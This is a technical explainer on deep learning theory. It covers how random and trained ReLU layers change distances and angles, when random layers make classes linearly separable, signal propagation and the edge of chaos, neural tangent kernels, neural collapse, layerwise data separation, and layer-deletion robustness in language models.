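The theorems about activation patterns and recovering the input don't use the faulty formula. The theorem about angles also survives, because its proof relies on an inequality that has the correct sign. It states that the cosine of the output angle is close to

cos θ + (sin θ − θ·cos θ)/π.

By this formula, angles up to 45° shrink by only about 5%, and angles between 90° and 180° end up between 71° and 90°. The layer therefore compresses the data but keeps the angles in order from smallest to largest. For inputs of equal length, it keeps the distances in order too.

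A random layer is therefore stable, and a wide enough one allows us to recover its input, but it has no built-in tendency to separate classes, because its weights are set without using the labels. If we relabel the data, the layer changes every distance exactly as before. Giryes and colleagues recognised part of this in 2015, writing that if a point forms the same angle with a member of its own class and a member of another, the layer changes both distances about equally. They therefore expected training to determine which angles are favoured, and compared random and trained networks to test this.

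### From one layer to many

The theorems require the layer to be wide compared with the Gaussian mean width of its input. To apply them to a second layer, Giryes and colleagues had to show that the first layer does not make the data much more complicated. They used the covering number N(K, ε), which is the smallest number of balls of radius ε that together contain the set K.

ReLU never moves two numbers farther apart, so it cannot make a ball's contents spread out. The linear map can stretch distances slightly, by a factor of at most 1 + ω(K)/√m according to the bound they use. The layer's outputs therefore satisfy

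N(outputs, ε) ≤ N(K, ε/(1 + ω(K)/√m)).

For example, suppose the Gaussian mean width ω(K) of the inputs is 10 and the layer has 10,000 units. If 500 balls of radius 1 cover the inputs, then 500 balls of radius 1.1 cover the outputs. A standard inequality converts covering numbers into a bound on the Gaussian mean width, so the next layer receives data that are not much more complex than the original inputs.

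This lets us apply the results on distances, angles and recovery to each layer in turn, although the errors accumulate and the changes in angle compound. We can't apply the theorem on activation patterns layer by layer, because it compares angles between inputs with differences between patterns, and the next layer's input is not a pattern.

Giryes and colleagues also used covering numbers to estimate how many training examples would represent all the data. Their estimate, which they describe as too pessimistic, grows exponentially with ω(K)²/ε².

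### When random layers make classes linearly separable

Gulcu and Güngör concluded that random weights alone don't help to explain why deep networks classify so well. But a random layer can make classification easier even while it shrinks distances. The output layer of a two-class classifier only needs the classes to be linearly separable, meaning that a hyperplane can separate one class from the other.

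If the input 0 belongs to one class and the inputs −1 and 1 belong to another, no single threshold separates the classes. The units h₁ = ReLU(x) and h₂ = ReLU(−x) map −1, 0 and 1 to (0, 1), (0, 0) and (1, 0). The line h₁ + h₂ = ½ then separates the classes, although no distance between the points has grown.

Without biases, these layers cannot make some classes linearly separable. Suppose the inputs are 1, 2 and 3, and 2 belongs to a different class from the others. Doubling an input doubles every output, so the three outputs also lie on a line from the origin, with the second halfway between the first and third. No hyperplane can separate the second from the other two, however many such layers we add. Giryes and colleagues had acknowledged a similar problem with classes that form two concentric spheres, which cannot be distinguished by angle.

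#### Two random layers

Dirksen and colleagues add random biases, drawn uniformly between −λ and λ. They prove that for any two bounded classes, A and B, that are at least some distance δ apart, two wide enough random layers make the classes linearly separable with high probability. The proof covers each class with small balls and has four steps.

1. A random hyperplane separates two given points at distance δ with a probability of order δ/λ. If the first layer is wide enough, then for every ball centre in A and every ball centre in B, some units are off at the first and on at the second.
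2. For one centre in A, add up all the units that are off there. The sum is zero at that centre and positive at every centre in B, so a hyperplane separates this one centre from all those in B.
3. The layer roughly preserves distances between nearby points, so the hyperplane also separates the whole ball around that centre from the whole of B.
4. Some units in the second layer will happen to be on for that entire ball and off for all of B. Once every ball in A has such a unit, the sum of these units is positive on A and zero on B.

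The first layer can be fairly narrow, because its units only have to separate pairs of points. For a finite data set, its width grows with the logarithm of the number of points. In the second layer, a random hyperplane has to separate entire sets, and the chance of that falls exponentially as the sets' squared Gaussian mean width grows. In the worst case, the second layer's width grows exponentially with the number of inputs.

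For finite data sets, the theorem holds for any assignment of labels. Random layers can therefore make even randomly labelled data linearly separable, and an output layer fitted to that data then memorises the labels. This is compatible with the corrected distance formula because the random layers provide many features without using the labels, and only the output layer uses the labels to combine those features.

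#### One random layer

Ghosal, Mahankali and Sun (2022) proved in *Randomly Initialized One-Layer Neural Networks Make Data Linearly Separable* that a single random layer makes two classes linearly separable if it is wide enough. For a finite data set, they order the points by their distance from the origin. Each point needs a unit that is on at that point but off at every point of the other class that is no farther from the origin. A hyperplane that cuts off a small cap around the point defines such a unit, and a wide random layer will contain one for every point.

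We can then choose the output weights one at a time, starting with the innermost point. Each new weight has the sign of its point's class and is large enough to outweigh the units already included. The points further in stay correctly classified, because the new unit is off at those of the other class and moves the output in the right direction at those of its own class.

The width given by this theorem can be impractically large, and the guaranteed margin, which is the distance from the hyperplane to the nearest output, can be impractically small. For 100 points in a ball of radius 1, with points of different classes at least 1 apart, the theorem guarantees a 99% chance of success with about 75,000 units in three dimensions and about 712 billion in ten. The guaranteed margin in three dimensions is only about 2·10⁻¹⁷⁰, far too small for ordinary computer arithmetic, though the actual margin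 may be much larger.

In a second theorem, Ghosal and colleagues replace the number of dimensions with a quantity based on the squared Gaussian mean width. This helps with data with a simple structure, but the required layer width still grows exponentially with that quantity.

#### Narrower layers and classes without limits

In November 2026, Liu and Yang's *Two-Layer Random ReLU Networks Can Separate Disjoint Classes* reduced the required width's dependence on dimension. They assume that each class consists of finitely many convex pieces, which may extend to infinity. If the pieces meet certain conditions, two random layers separate the classes, and the width each layer needs grows at most linearly with the data's effective dimension. The widths can still grow exponentially with other quantities, such as the number of pieces. They also describe classes for which the widths cannot grow more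 slowly, because a narrower layer would probably give two points from different classes the same output.

They tested this with four small sets arranged like the inputs of exclusive-or, in a space of 1,024 dimensions. They kept the squared Gaussian width of the directions between the sets at about 0.5 while varying the number of dimensions involved from 32 to 512. In every case, layers of 16 and 24 units separated the classes in at least 190 of 200 trials. When they fixed the number of dimensions at 128 and raised the squared width to 3, the layers needed 56 and 256 units. The difficulty therefore depended more on the effective size of the sets than on the number of dimensions.

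One condition is that the directions from a piece of one class to a piece of the other must not include two opposite directions, even in the limit. Three parallel strips that extend forever to the right violate this condition. One class is the strip where x₂ is between −½ and ½, and the other consists of the strips where x₂ is between 1 and 2 or between −2 and −1. The directions from the middle strip to either outer strip come arbitrarily close to both exactly left and exactly right.

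Liu and Yang prove that random ReLU networks of any fixed depth and width fail to separate these strips, with probability 1. Far enough to the right, the strips have crossed all the network's boundaries, so the network is a single affine map there. It therefore sends a point in the middle of the central strip to the midpoint between the outputs of two points in the outer strips, and no hyperplane can separate a midpoint from both ends. Yet two units with chosen weights are enough, since

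ReLU(x₂) + ReLU(−x₂) − ¾

is at least ¼ on the outer strips and at most −¼ on the central one. Both units switch exactly along the line x₂ = 0, parallel to the strips, and random weights have no chance of producing a boundary in exactly that direction.

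## What happens to distances through many random layers

A random ReLU layer shrinks the angle between any two inputs, and a deep random network repeats this at every layer. If the layers are very wide and have no biases, an angle θ becomes θ′, where

cos θ′ = (sin θ + (π − θ)·cos θ)/π.

The next layer applies the same formula to θ′. Two perpendicular inputs are 71° apart after one layer, 60° after two and 53° after three. The angle keeps falling towards zero, so a very deep random network maps all inputs to vectors that point in almost the same direction.

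### Why the angle falls slowly

For a small angle in radians, sin θ − θ·cos θ is about θ³/3, so the formula becomes

cos θ′ ≈ cos θ + θ³/(3π).

The cosine of a small angle is about 1 − θ²/2. Substituting this on both sides gives θ′² ≈ θ² − 2θ³/(3π), and taking the square root gives θ′ ≈ θ − θ²/(3π). It follows that

1/θ′ ≈ 1/θ + 1/(3π).

Each layer therefore adds about the same amount to 1/θ. After many layers, the starting value hardly matters, and the angle after ℓ layers is roughly 3π/ℓ.

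| Layers | Angle, starting from 90° | Angle, starting from 30° | 3π/ℓ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 71° | 28° | too large to apply |
| 10 | 29° | 19° | 54° |
| 100 | 4.8° | 4.5° | 5.4° |
| 1,000 | 0.53° | 0.53° | 0.54° |

The two starting angles differ by a factor of three, but after 100 layers they differ by less than 10%. The network has lost most of the difference between a similar pair of inputs and a dissimilar one.

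"Distance-preserving" therefore describes one wide layer fairly well, but not a deep stack. With the standard weight variance of 2/n, one layer reduces the squared distance between two inputs by at most about half. For perpendicular inputs of equal length, ten layers reduce it to about 1/8 of its original value, compared with 1/1,024 if every layer halved it, because each layer removes a smaller fraction as the angle shrinks. After 100 layers it is about 1/280 of its original value.

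### Order and chaos

Other non-linearities can push inputs apart instead. Poole, Lahiri and colleagues (2016), in *Exponential expressivity in deep neural networks through transient chaos*, worked out when this happens in very wide random networks. In a layer with N inputs, they gave the weights variance σ_w²/N and the biases variance σ_b². They then tracked two quantities from layer to layer.

The first, q, is the average squared size of the weighted sums in a layer. If φ is the non-linearity and z is a Gaussian number with variance 1, the next layer has

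q′ = σ_w² · (average of φ(√q·z)²) + σ_b².

For tanh, an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1, q often settles at a fixed value q* within four layers.

The second quantity is the correlation between the weighted sums for two inputs. In a ReLU network without biases, this is the cosine of the angle between the inputs to the layer. Two identical inputs have a correlation of 1 and keep it at every layer. What happens to two nearly identical inputs depends on

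χ = σ_w² · (average of φ′(√q*·z)²),

where φ′ is the slope of φ. A layer multiplies the squared distance between two very close inputs by χ. If χ is below 1, the network is in the ordered phase, and all inputs converge. If χ is above 1, it is in the chaotic phase, where nearby inputs separate until their correlation settles at some value below 1. The boundary, where χ = 1, is called the edge of chaos. In simulations with 1,000 units per layer, correlations typically took about 20 layers to settle.

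The slope of ReLU is 1 for half the draws of z and 0 for the rest, so χ = σ_w²/2. The standard weight variance of 2/n sets σ_w² to 2, which puts a ReLU network exactly on the boundary. *On the Impact of the Activation Function on Deep Neural Networks Training* (2019) proves that correlations still converge to 1 there, though more slowly than exponentially. Changing the weight variance doesn't prevent this convergence in a ReLU network without biases, because it rescales every vector without changing the angles between them.

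### How deep a signal survives

In *Deep Information Propagation* (2016), Schoenholz, Gilmer and colleagues used this to make a prediction about training. Away from the boundary, the correlation approaches its final value exponentially, with the remaining gap shrinking by a factor of e every ξ layers. In the ordered phase, ξ = −1/ln χ, which is about 9.5 layers for χ = 0.9 and about 100 for χ = 0.99. It grows without limit as χ approaches 1.

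Training computes gradients from the output backwards, and each layer multiplies the average squared gradient by about the same χ. Over 100 layers, χ = 0.9 shrinks it by a factor of about 38,000, so the early layers barely learn, while χ = 1.1 enlarges it by a factor of about 14,000.

Schoenholz and colleagues trained fully connected tanh networks with 10 to 300 layers on MNIST digits and CIFAR-10 photographs, varying σ_w² from 1 to 4. Networks trained successfully if their depth was no more than about 6ξ. By that depth the gap has shrunk about 400-fold, so networks can train even when most of the gap is gone. The limit did not obviously depend on the data set, the length of training or the variant of gradient descent. Nobody had predicted the factor of six, and the researchers did not explain it.

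Experiments with dropout tested whether the correlations or the gradients limit trainable depth. Dropout switches off randomly chosen units during training, which makes even two copies of the same input diverge. This keeps ξ finite for every choice of weights, but gradients near the old boundary remain stable in size. Dropping just 1% of the units limited trainable depth to about 100 layers, and ξ predicted that limit well, so stable gradients were not enough to make deeper networks trainable.

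*The Nonlinearity Coefficient* (2021) objects that this literature never defines "signal propagation", and that no meaningful definition would tie it to correlation. This is a fair criticism of the term, because two outputs can be 99% correlated and still differ, so a high correlation doesn't show that a network has erased the difference between its inputs. But the training experiments don't depend on the term. They show that networks are hard to train when their starting weights make all inputs look alike or make similar inputs look unrelated.

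### What finite width changes

These formulas describe averages over infinitely many units. In a real layer, the factor by which a distance changes fluctuates around its average, and these fluctuations accumulate across layers. Suppose each layer multiplies a distance by 1.1 or 0.9 with equal probability. A typical network has about equal numbers of each factor, and each pair multiplies the distance by 1.1 × 0.9 = 0.99. After 100 layers, the typical distance has fallen to about 60% of its original value. The average over many networks is unchanged, because a few networks have unusually large distances.

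Jakub and Nica (2023), in *Depth Degeneracy in Neural Networks*, calculated this effect for the angle in ReLU networks. When the angle is small and the width n is large,

ln sin²θ′ ≈ ln sin²θ − 2θ/(3π) − 2/n.

The middle term gives the slow decay of the infinitely wide network. The last term shrinks the typical angle by a further factor of e^(−1/n) at every layer, which makes the decay exponential. In a network with 100 layers of 100 units, these further factors multiply to 0.37. Angles also vary so widely between networks of this size that one differing from the typical angle by a factor of four is unremarkable. The infinite-width formula is therefore unreliable once the depth is comparable to the width.

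Jakub and Nica then trained 45 architectures ten times each on three image datasets. Architectures with smaller predicted starting angles tended to have lower test accuracy. Each run made only one pass over the data, so the experiment shows that these networks learn slowly, but not that they can never learn the task.

For tanh, finite width also moves the edge of chaos. Caesar (2026) found in *Finite-width shift of the edge of chaos in deep neural networks* that preserving distances in a typical network of width N requires raising σ_w² by about 8/N when σ_b² is 0.05. Earlier calculations had shown no such shift, while simulations had shown one. Both could be right, because the calculations averaged over many networks and each simulation followed a single network.

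The shift matters less for training than for the gradients. Caesar trained tanh networks with 96 layers of 64 units on MNIST, without the usual aids for training deep networks. With a standard rule for setting the starting weights, the networks reached 71% accuracy on average. Starting from a well-chosen point on the infinite-width boundary gave 89%, and correcting that point for finite width gave 90%, a difference within the statistical error. Standard ReLU networks of the same size reached 49%. Replacing ReLU with a version that passes on part of each negative input raised this to 92.5%, not counting the 21 of 100 networks whose training diverged.

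### Skip connections and normalisation

Most deep networks in use, including transformers, avoid the problem by adding each block's input to its output. These residual, or skip, connections let part of each vector pass through unchanged.

Suppose each block contains a random ReLU layer followed by a random linear map, with weights that keep the average length of a vector the same. Adding each block's input to its output, without scaling either, roughly halves the rate at which the angle shrinks, but also doubles the vector's squared length at every block. A common remedy, described in *Feature Learning Dynamics in Infinite-Depth Neural Networks* (2025), is to multiply each block's output by 1/√L before adding the input, where L is the number of blocks. In a very wide network, the angle between perpendicular inputs then falls only to about 75°, whether the network has 100 blocks or 1,000.

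Yang and Schoenholz (2017), in *Mean Field Residual Networks*, analysed the case without this scaling. For tanh and several other non-linearities, skip connections slowed the convergence of correlations from exponential to polynomial, so a network of practical depth stays near the edge of chaos without careful tuning. The best starting variances depended on depth, so standard rules that ignore it cannot be optimal for these networks.

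Normalisation, which rescales the numbers inside a network to a standard size, helps less. Dividing a vector by its length leaves its direction unchanged, so it can't restore the angle between two vectors once that angle is lost. Batch normalisation standardises each unit's values across a group of examples. *A Mean Field Theory of Batch Normalization* (2019) shows that batch normalisation itself makes gradients grow exponentially with depth in fully connected networks without skip connections. No choice of weight variance or non-linearity removes the growth, although keeping the network nearly linear reduces it.

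### The same problem in transformers

In a transformer, the vectors for different tokens of the same text may become too similar. If attention gives every position equal weight, each token receives the same average and all the vectors end up pointing in the same direction. Researchers call this rank collapse.

*Two failure modes of deep transformers and how to avoid them* (Giorlandino and Goldt, 2025) derives a threshold for how random attention behaves in the limit of very wide models and very long texts. The typical size of the random attention scores is written as β√(ln T), where T is the number of tokens. Below a critical β, which is √2 for perpendicular tokens of standard length, attention spreads over the whole text and averages the tokens together. Above it, attention concentrates on a few tokens determined by the random weights. At twice the critical value, attention is about as concentrated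 as if each position attended equally to two tokens, however long the text.

Skip connections can prevent the first failure but not the second, so Giorlandino and Goldt recommend small attention weights and strong skip connections. They tested the theory on a 60-layer version of BERT, an older Google language model. As the theory predicted, the model could not learn when its starting weights came from either failure region. The theory fits less well for models that generate text, where each token can attend only to earlier ones. Early tokens have too little text before them for the long-text limit to apply, and the collapse appears among later tokens.

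### Infinitely wide networks as Gaussian processes

The correlation between two inputs also determines what kind of function a wide random network computes. The network's output is a sum of contributions from many units, each multiplied by an independent random weight, so by the central limit theorem it is approximately Gaussian. The outputs for any set of inputs are jointly Gaussian for the same reason. This makes the network a draw from a Gaussian process, a random function fully described by the correlations between its outputs for each pair of inputs. The function that gives these correlations is called the kernel.

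Radford Neal derived this for one hidden layer in 1994. *Deep Neural Networks as Gaussian Processes* (2017) and *Gaussian Process Behaviour in Wide Deep Neural Networks* (Matthews, Rowland and colleagues, 2018) extended it to deeper networks. The kernel comes from applying the correlation map once per hidden layer. For a ReLU network without biases, the outputs for two perpendicular inputs of equal length have a correlation of 0.32 with one hidden layer, 0.87 with ten and 0.996 with 100. A very deep random network is therefore nearly constant on inputs of a fixed length, and the random weights determine the constant.

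### Training with a fixed kernel

Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, described what gradient descent does to such a network. They defined a second kernel,

K(x, x′) = sum over all parameters p of (∂f(x)/∂p)·(∂f(x′)/∂p),

where f is the network's output. It measures how much a small training step on the example x′ changes the output for x. If the same parameters strongly affect both outputs, correcting one also moves the other.

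In an ordinary network, K depends on the random weights and changes during training. Jacot and colleagues proved that with their scaling of the weights, K approaches a fixed formula as the width grows, and in that limit it stays constant during training. With squared error and very small steps, the outputs then follow a linear equation with an exact solution. The result is kernel regression, a standard statistical method that makes each prediction by combining the training answers according to the kernel.

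With a single training example, the calculation is short. Take an infinitely wide ReLU network with one hidden layer and no biases, and train it to output 1 for one input. For another input of the same length at angle θ, the trained output, averaged over random starting weights, is K(x, x′)/K(x′, x′), which equals

½·[cos θ·(π − θ)/π + (sin θ + (π − θ)·cos θ)/π].

The first term comes from training the hidden layer and the second from training the output layer. The formula gives 0.80 at 30°, 0.47 at 60°, 0.16 at 90° and 0 for the opposite input. No simulation is necessary, and the answer depends only on the architecture and the scale of the starting weights.

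#### Why the layers barely change

The theory is exact because each hidden unit hardly changes. Under this scaling, the output is a weighted sum of n units, with weights of typical size 1/√n. To raise the output by 1, each unit needs to change by only about 1/√n in the direction that raises it, since n·(1/√n)·(1/√n) = 1. With 10,000 units, each changes by about 0.01. The hidden layers therefore represent each input almost exactly as they did before training, but Jacot and colleagues point out that the small changes matter collectively, so these layers do contribute to learning.

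Yang and Hu (2020), in *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks*, called this a "fatal weakness" of the theory as a model of practical networks. Engineers often train a network on one task and reuse its hidden layers for another, which would be pointless if those layers stayed essentially random after training. In a test on word vectors, the fixed-kernel network placed the names of American cities and states essentially at random, whereas networks that learned features separated the two groups.

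#### Scalings that let features change

If the output weights have size 1/n instead of 1/√n, each unit has to change by about 1 to move the output by 1. Training then changes the hidden layers however wide they are, provided the step size grows with the width. Yang and Hu proved that, within a family of scalings for the weights and step sizes, every scaling that allows stable, non-trivial training leads to either a fixed kernel or changing features in the infinite-width limit, but never both. The usual scaling leads to a fixed kernel. Their alternative, maximal update parametrisation, lets every layer change as much as it can without its values diverging, and is the basis of the rule for adjusting step sizes to a network's width.

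The distinction also appears at ordinary widths. Simon and colleagues repeated an experiment in which a network with 200 hidden units is trained to imitate a network with three. When they multiplied the larger network's output by a small constant, its hidden weights grew and turned towards the directions of the three target units. With a large constant, the error still fell but the weights hardly moved, which is called lazy training.

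Feature-learning limits are harder to use because the kernel changes as the network learns. There is usually no formula for the final predictions, so researchers have to follow the whole course of training. The fixed kernel gives formulas, but Simon and colleagues note that it often overestimates how many examples a network needs.

### Where the theory stands

Fixed kernels may still describe fine-tuning, which adjusts an already trained language model to a new task and may move its weights very little. *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that fine-tuning with a penalty on large changes is close to kernel regression with the neural tangent kernel. This kernel comes from trained weights, so it already contains whatever features the original training produced. *Revisiting the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2025) argues that "lazy" is too strong even for the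 original limit, and describes a way to recover changing features from it.

Much recent work on transformers concerns depth. *Homogenized Transformers* (2026) explains that a model can avoid rank collapse and still be lazy, because rank collapse concerns the starting weights while laziness concerns training. *Don't be lazy* (2025) shows that some rules for scaling up language models leave individual layers close to their linear approximations, which wastes depth. The rule it proposes avoids this and needed 12–34% less computation than the best earlier rule.

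Theorists have not agreed on how strongly to shrink each block of a residual network as the number of blocks L grows. With a factor of 1/L, a vector changes smoothly from block to block, while with 1/√L it moves more like a random walk. Simon and colleagues report that the two choices lead realistic transformers to qualitatively different solutions, and that it is unclear which limit matters more. According to *Learning Rate Transfer in Normalized Transformers* (2026), researchers agree that good step sizes carry over from shallow to deep models with 1/L, but disagree about the alternatives. The paper also warns that with 1/L, the features the blocks learn may not be varied enough.

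## What training changes in the way layers treat classes

A random layer changes the distance between two inputs according to their lengths and the angle between them, regardless of their labels. Training uses the labels, so comparing a trained network with a random one of the same architecture shows what training on them changes. In image classifiers, training brings inputs of the same class closer together relative to the distance between classes. In many of these classifiers, the overlap between classes falls by about the same factor at every layer, and nobody has fully explained why. Language models have no small set of classes, so researchers often study their layers by removing or swapping them.

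### Random and trained networks compared

Giryes and colleagues measured how layers move the images that are hardest to classify. For each image, they found the distance to the farthest image of its own class and to the nearest image of another class. They measured both distances between the raw images and again at the output of the last convolutional layer, then divided each output distance by the corresponding raw distance. They used small networks for MNIST and CIFAR-10, with test errors of 1% and 18%, and a 19-layer network for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. They repeated the measurements in networks with random weights.

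On CIFAR-10, the trained networks shrank the distance between an image and the farthest image of its class more than the random network did, and moved the nearest images of other classes farther away. Both effects grew with more training. The results were similar on ImageNet, but the difference was smaller on MNIST, where the classes are well separated from the start. Training only slightly changed the distances between randomly chosen pairs of images. Giryes and colleagues concluded that training mainly affects points near the boundaries between classes.

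The corrected distance formula, which reversed a sign in their theory, fits the results for random pairs. Gulcu and Güngör point out that its bounds are the same for every pair, and that the random networks treated same-class and different-class pairs alike. They also argue that the formula explains why the nearest other-class distances shrank in random networks while the farthest same-class distances did not.

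This second argument is weaker because the formula depends on angles, not classes. The farthest image of the same class is usually at a larger angle than the nearest image of another class, so a random layer should shrink the same-class distance more. If the angles were 90° and 60°, for example, one random layer would reduce the squared distances to 34% and 39% of their original values.

Selection may explain the pattern better. Suppose a random network changes every distance by up to 5% in either direction. Among thousands of images at similar distances, one that happened to move closer becomes the nearest, and one that happened to move away becomes the farthest. So the smallest distance falls and the largest rises, even if the average stays the same. Comparing random and trained networks is still informative, because the same selection applies to both.

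Training also makes the weights depend on the data set. *Task-dependent clustering in permutation-aligned neural network weights* compared 30 networks after removing differences due only to the order of the units or the scaling of their weights. Before training, the average dissimilarity was 0.269 whether two networks were assigned the same data set or different ones. After half a pass through the data, it was 0.077 for pairs with the same data set and 0.236 for pairs with different ones, and it stayed close to those values until the end of training.

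### Neural collapse

Giryes and colleagues stopped measuring before the fully connected layers. Later work found a much simpler arrangement at the last hidden layer, which Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, named neural collapse. It has four properties, which networks approach as training continues:

1. All training examples of a class produce nearly the same output from the last hidden layer, so each class shrinks towards its mean.
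2. Measured from their common average, the class means have equal lengths and are separated by equal angles, as large as possible.
3. The output weights for each class point in the same direction as its mean.
4. The network chooses the class whose mean is nearest.

The second property makes the class means the corners of a regular simplex, such as an equilateral triangle for three classes or a regular tetrahedron for four. We can work out the angle from the fact that the means, measured from their average, add up to zero. If there are C means of length 1, the squared length of their sum is C + C(C − 1)·cos θ. Setting this to zero gives

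cos θ = −1/(C − 1).

The angle is 120° for three classes, about 96° for ten and barely more than 90° for a thousand.

Papyan and colleagues trained 480 networks with three kinds of architecture (VGG, ResNet and DenseNet) on seven image datasets, including MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. They continued training long after the networks classified almost every training image correctly. The weights keep changing in this phase because the loss can still fall. The usual loss, cross-entropy, is minus the logarithm of the probability the network assigns to the right class, so raising that probability from 0.9 to 0.99 reduces the loss from 0.105 to 0.010 without changing any classification.

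#### What theorists can prove about it

Papyan and colleagues proved that the last two properties follow from the first two if the outputs of the last hidden layer are fixed and training adjusts only the output layer. Their proofs cover both squared error and cross-entropy. With squared error, the best output weights for each class are proportional to its mean, because a regular simplex is equally spread out in every direction it spans. The fourth property then follows from

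|h − μ|² = |h|² − 2h·μ + |μ|²,

where h is the hidden layer's output for an image and μ is a class mean, both measured from the common average. The first term is the same for every class, and so is the last, because the means have equal lengths. The nearest mean is therefore the one with the largest h·μ, which is also the class with the highest score.

The first two properties need a different explanation. *Trojan Cleansing with Neural Collapse* (2024) mentions "unconstrained features" models, which assume that the earlier layers can produce any output, so training can set the last hidden layer's outputs directly. Suppose the loss is cross-entropy plus a penalty on the squared length of each of these outputs. If the final layer's weights are held fixed, finding the best output is the same minimisation problem for every example of a class, and the penalty ensures that it has only one solution.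 All examples of a class therefore have the same best output, which is the first property. A longer argument shows that the second property, the simplex, follows if the classes are equally large and the layer is wide enough.

These models leave out the images, so their conclusion holds for any labels, including random ones. Collapse on the training data therefore doesn't show that a network has learned anything true about the classes. *Characterizing Inter-Layer Functional Mappings of Deep Learning Models* (2019) included a control in which the examples of different classes came from the same distribution. Training still separated the classes, although there was no real difference to learn, and the paper attributed this separation to memorisation.

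#### Whether collapse helps on new images

Papyan and colleagues reported that test accuracy usually improved when they kept training networks after training error reached about zero. It rose in 18 of 21 combinations of architecture and data set, with a median gain of 0.35 percentage points. But on ImageNet, accuracy fell from 65.0% to 62.4% for DenseNet and from 65.4% to 64.5% for ResNet. The networks also became harder to fool with small changes to an image. These improvements coincided with collapse, but the step size also fell during training, so the experiments don't show that collapse caused them.

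*Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) found that networks could collapse on training images without doing so on test images. In several settings, networks performed worse on new images or on a second task when they had collapsed more. A second task may depend on distinctions within a class, such as those between dog breeds, which full collapse would erase. Ciceri, Cassani and colleagues similarly argue in *Inversion dynamics of class manifolds in deep learning reveals tradeoffs underlying generalisation* (2023) that separating the classes too much can cause overfitting.

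### How separation builds up across layers

Neural collapse describes only the end of a network late in training, so it doesn't show how much each earlier layer contributes. *How deep is deep enough?* (2018) found that classes became better separated from layer to layer in networks trained on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a similar collection of clothing images. The same happened over tens of layers in networks trained on MNIST without labels. Some separation can therefore come from the structure of the images, since images of the same digit resemble one another.

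He and Su (2022), in *A Law of Data Separation in Deep Learning*, found a more precise pattern. They measured the overlap between classes at each layer by

D = Tr(S_w S_b⁺).

The matrix S_w describes how examples vary around their class means, and S_b describes how the class means vary around the overall mean. The symbol ⁺ denotes an inverse restricted to the directions in which the class means differ, and Tr adds up the diagonal entries of the resulting matrix. If each example is a single number, D is the variance within classes divided by the variance between them. Suppose one class has the values 1 and 3 and another has 7 and 9. The variance within classes is 1, the class means are 2 and 8, and the variance between them is 9, so D = 1/9.

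In trained networks, He and Su found that

D_ℓ ≈ ρ^ℓ · D₀,

where D₀ is the overlap in the raw images, D_ℓ is the overlap after ℓ layers, and ρ is a number between 0 and 1. In a 20-layer network trained on Fashion-MNIST, ρ was 0.818, so the overlap halved about every three and a half layers. The 19 hidden layers together reduce it to about 2% of its original value. For fully connected ReLU networks with 4, 8 and 20 layers, the correlation between log D and the layer number was between −0.997 and −1.

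#### Where the law holds and where it fails

The pattern also appeared with other image collections, other step sizes and unequal class sizes, and in convolutional networks, although it was less exact in some of those. In networks with skip connections, it holds from block to block but not from layer to layer.

The law emerges only with training. Before training, D may rise from layer to layer. During training, the early layers at first reduce D fastest, and the later ones catch up. In the 20-layer Fashion-MNIST network, the pattern began to appear after about 100 passes through the data. It did not appear without batch normalisation, or in the language model BERT. It was also absent in an experiment with "frozen" training, in which weights stop being updated, although the training loss and accuracy were about the same as in a network that followed the law. The frozen network had a test accuracy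 of 19.7%, compared with 23.9% for the other.

More layers don't always help, because ρ, though constant across the layers of a network, can be closer to 1 in deeper networks. On Fashion-MNIST, networks with 20 layers ended with more overlap than those with 8. He and Su found the lowest final overlap at 6 layers for MNIST, 10 for Fashion-MNIST and 12 for CIFAR-10.

#### Possible explanations

He and Su show that equal progress at each layer would make separation more robust. Suppose two layers together reduce D to a quarter of its original value, and a disturbance raises each layer's factor by 0.01. If each layer halves D, the combined factor rises from 0.25 to 0.51 × 0.51 = 0.2601. If one layer leaves D unchanged and the other quarters it, the combined factor rises more, to 1.01 × 0.26 = 0.2626. But the argument assumes that disturbances affect every layer's factor equally, which He and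 Su consider unlikely in practice. It also doesn't explain how gradient descent produces equal progress.

Deep linear networks offer a partial explanation. *The Law of Parsimony in Gradient Descent for Learning Deep Linear Networks* (2023) proves, under certain conditions on the trained weights, that a measure of overlap falls at least geometrically from layer to layer. *Understanding Deep Representation Learning via Layerwise Feature Compression and Discrimination* (2023) gives a related result for variation within classes.

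A simple case shows how linear layers can do this. Suppose two classes differ only in x₁, examples within each class vary only in x₂, and every layer keeps x₁ and halves x₂. The total variance within classes then falls by a factor of four per layer, while the variance between classes stays the same. However, D ignores variation in directions where the class means don't differ, so it is zero throughout this example. He and Su say that linear maps generally leave D roughly unchanged, which makes the non-linearity essential to their law. The linear theorems therefore explain a similar but different regularity.

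*Spring block theory of feature learning in deep neural networks* compares the layers to a chain of blocks joined by springs. In this model, the amounts of noise and non-linearity determine whether all layers separate the data equally or the early or late ones do more. This fits the observation that equal separation across layers depends on the training conditions, but the spring model describes the network's overall behaviour without deriving it from the weights.

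He and Su infer from the law that a few units in one layer are unlikely to explain a prediction, and that people should therefore study all the layers together. The measurements support this only indirectly, because D is an average over the whole training set, and two layers that reduce it by the same factor may detect different things.

### Why language models need other measurements

If we treat each possible next token as a class, neural collapse cannot take its usual form, because a regular simplex with C corners needs C − 1 dimensions. Llama 3.1 70B, an open model Meta released in 2024, has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens but represents each position in a text by only 8,192 numbers. The same words can also have several reasonable continuations, so training doesn't reach zero error as it does for image classifiers.

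To test how much a model's predictions change when its layers are altered, Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, deleted layers or swapped neighbouring ones in eight language models without retraining them. The altered models kept 72–95% of their original accuracy, and models with more layers were more robust. Lad and colleagues suggest that the layers work in four stages. The first combines nearby tokens into larger units, the second builds up features, the third uses them to form predictions of the next token, and the last removes features that add noise.

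Skip connections make this robustness less surprising, because deleting a block removes only what it adds to the vector. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) found that deleting any single layer except the first hardly affected a transformer's predictions. It also cites an earlier finding by Veit and colleagues that image networks with skip connections tolerate the loss of a layer, while convolutional networks without them do not.

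High average accuracy can also hide the loss of an important ability. If we delete the second hidden unit of the hand-built exclusive-or network, its outputs are 0, 1, 1 and 2, so three of the four answers are still right. But the network can no longer return 0 when both inputs are 1, because it needs the deleted unit to bring the output back down.

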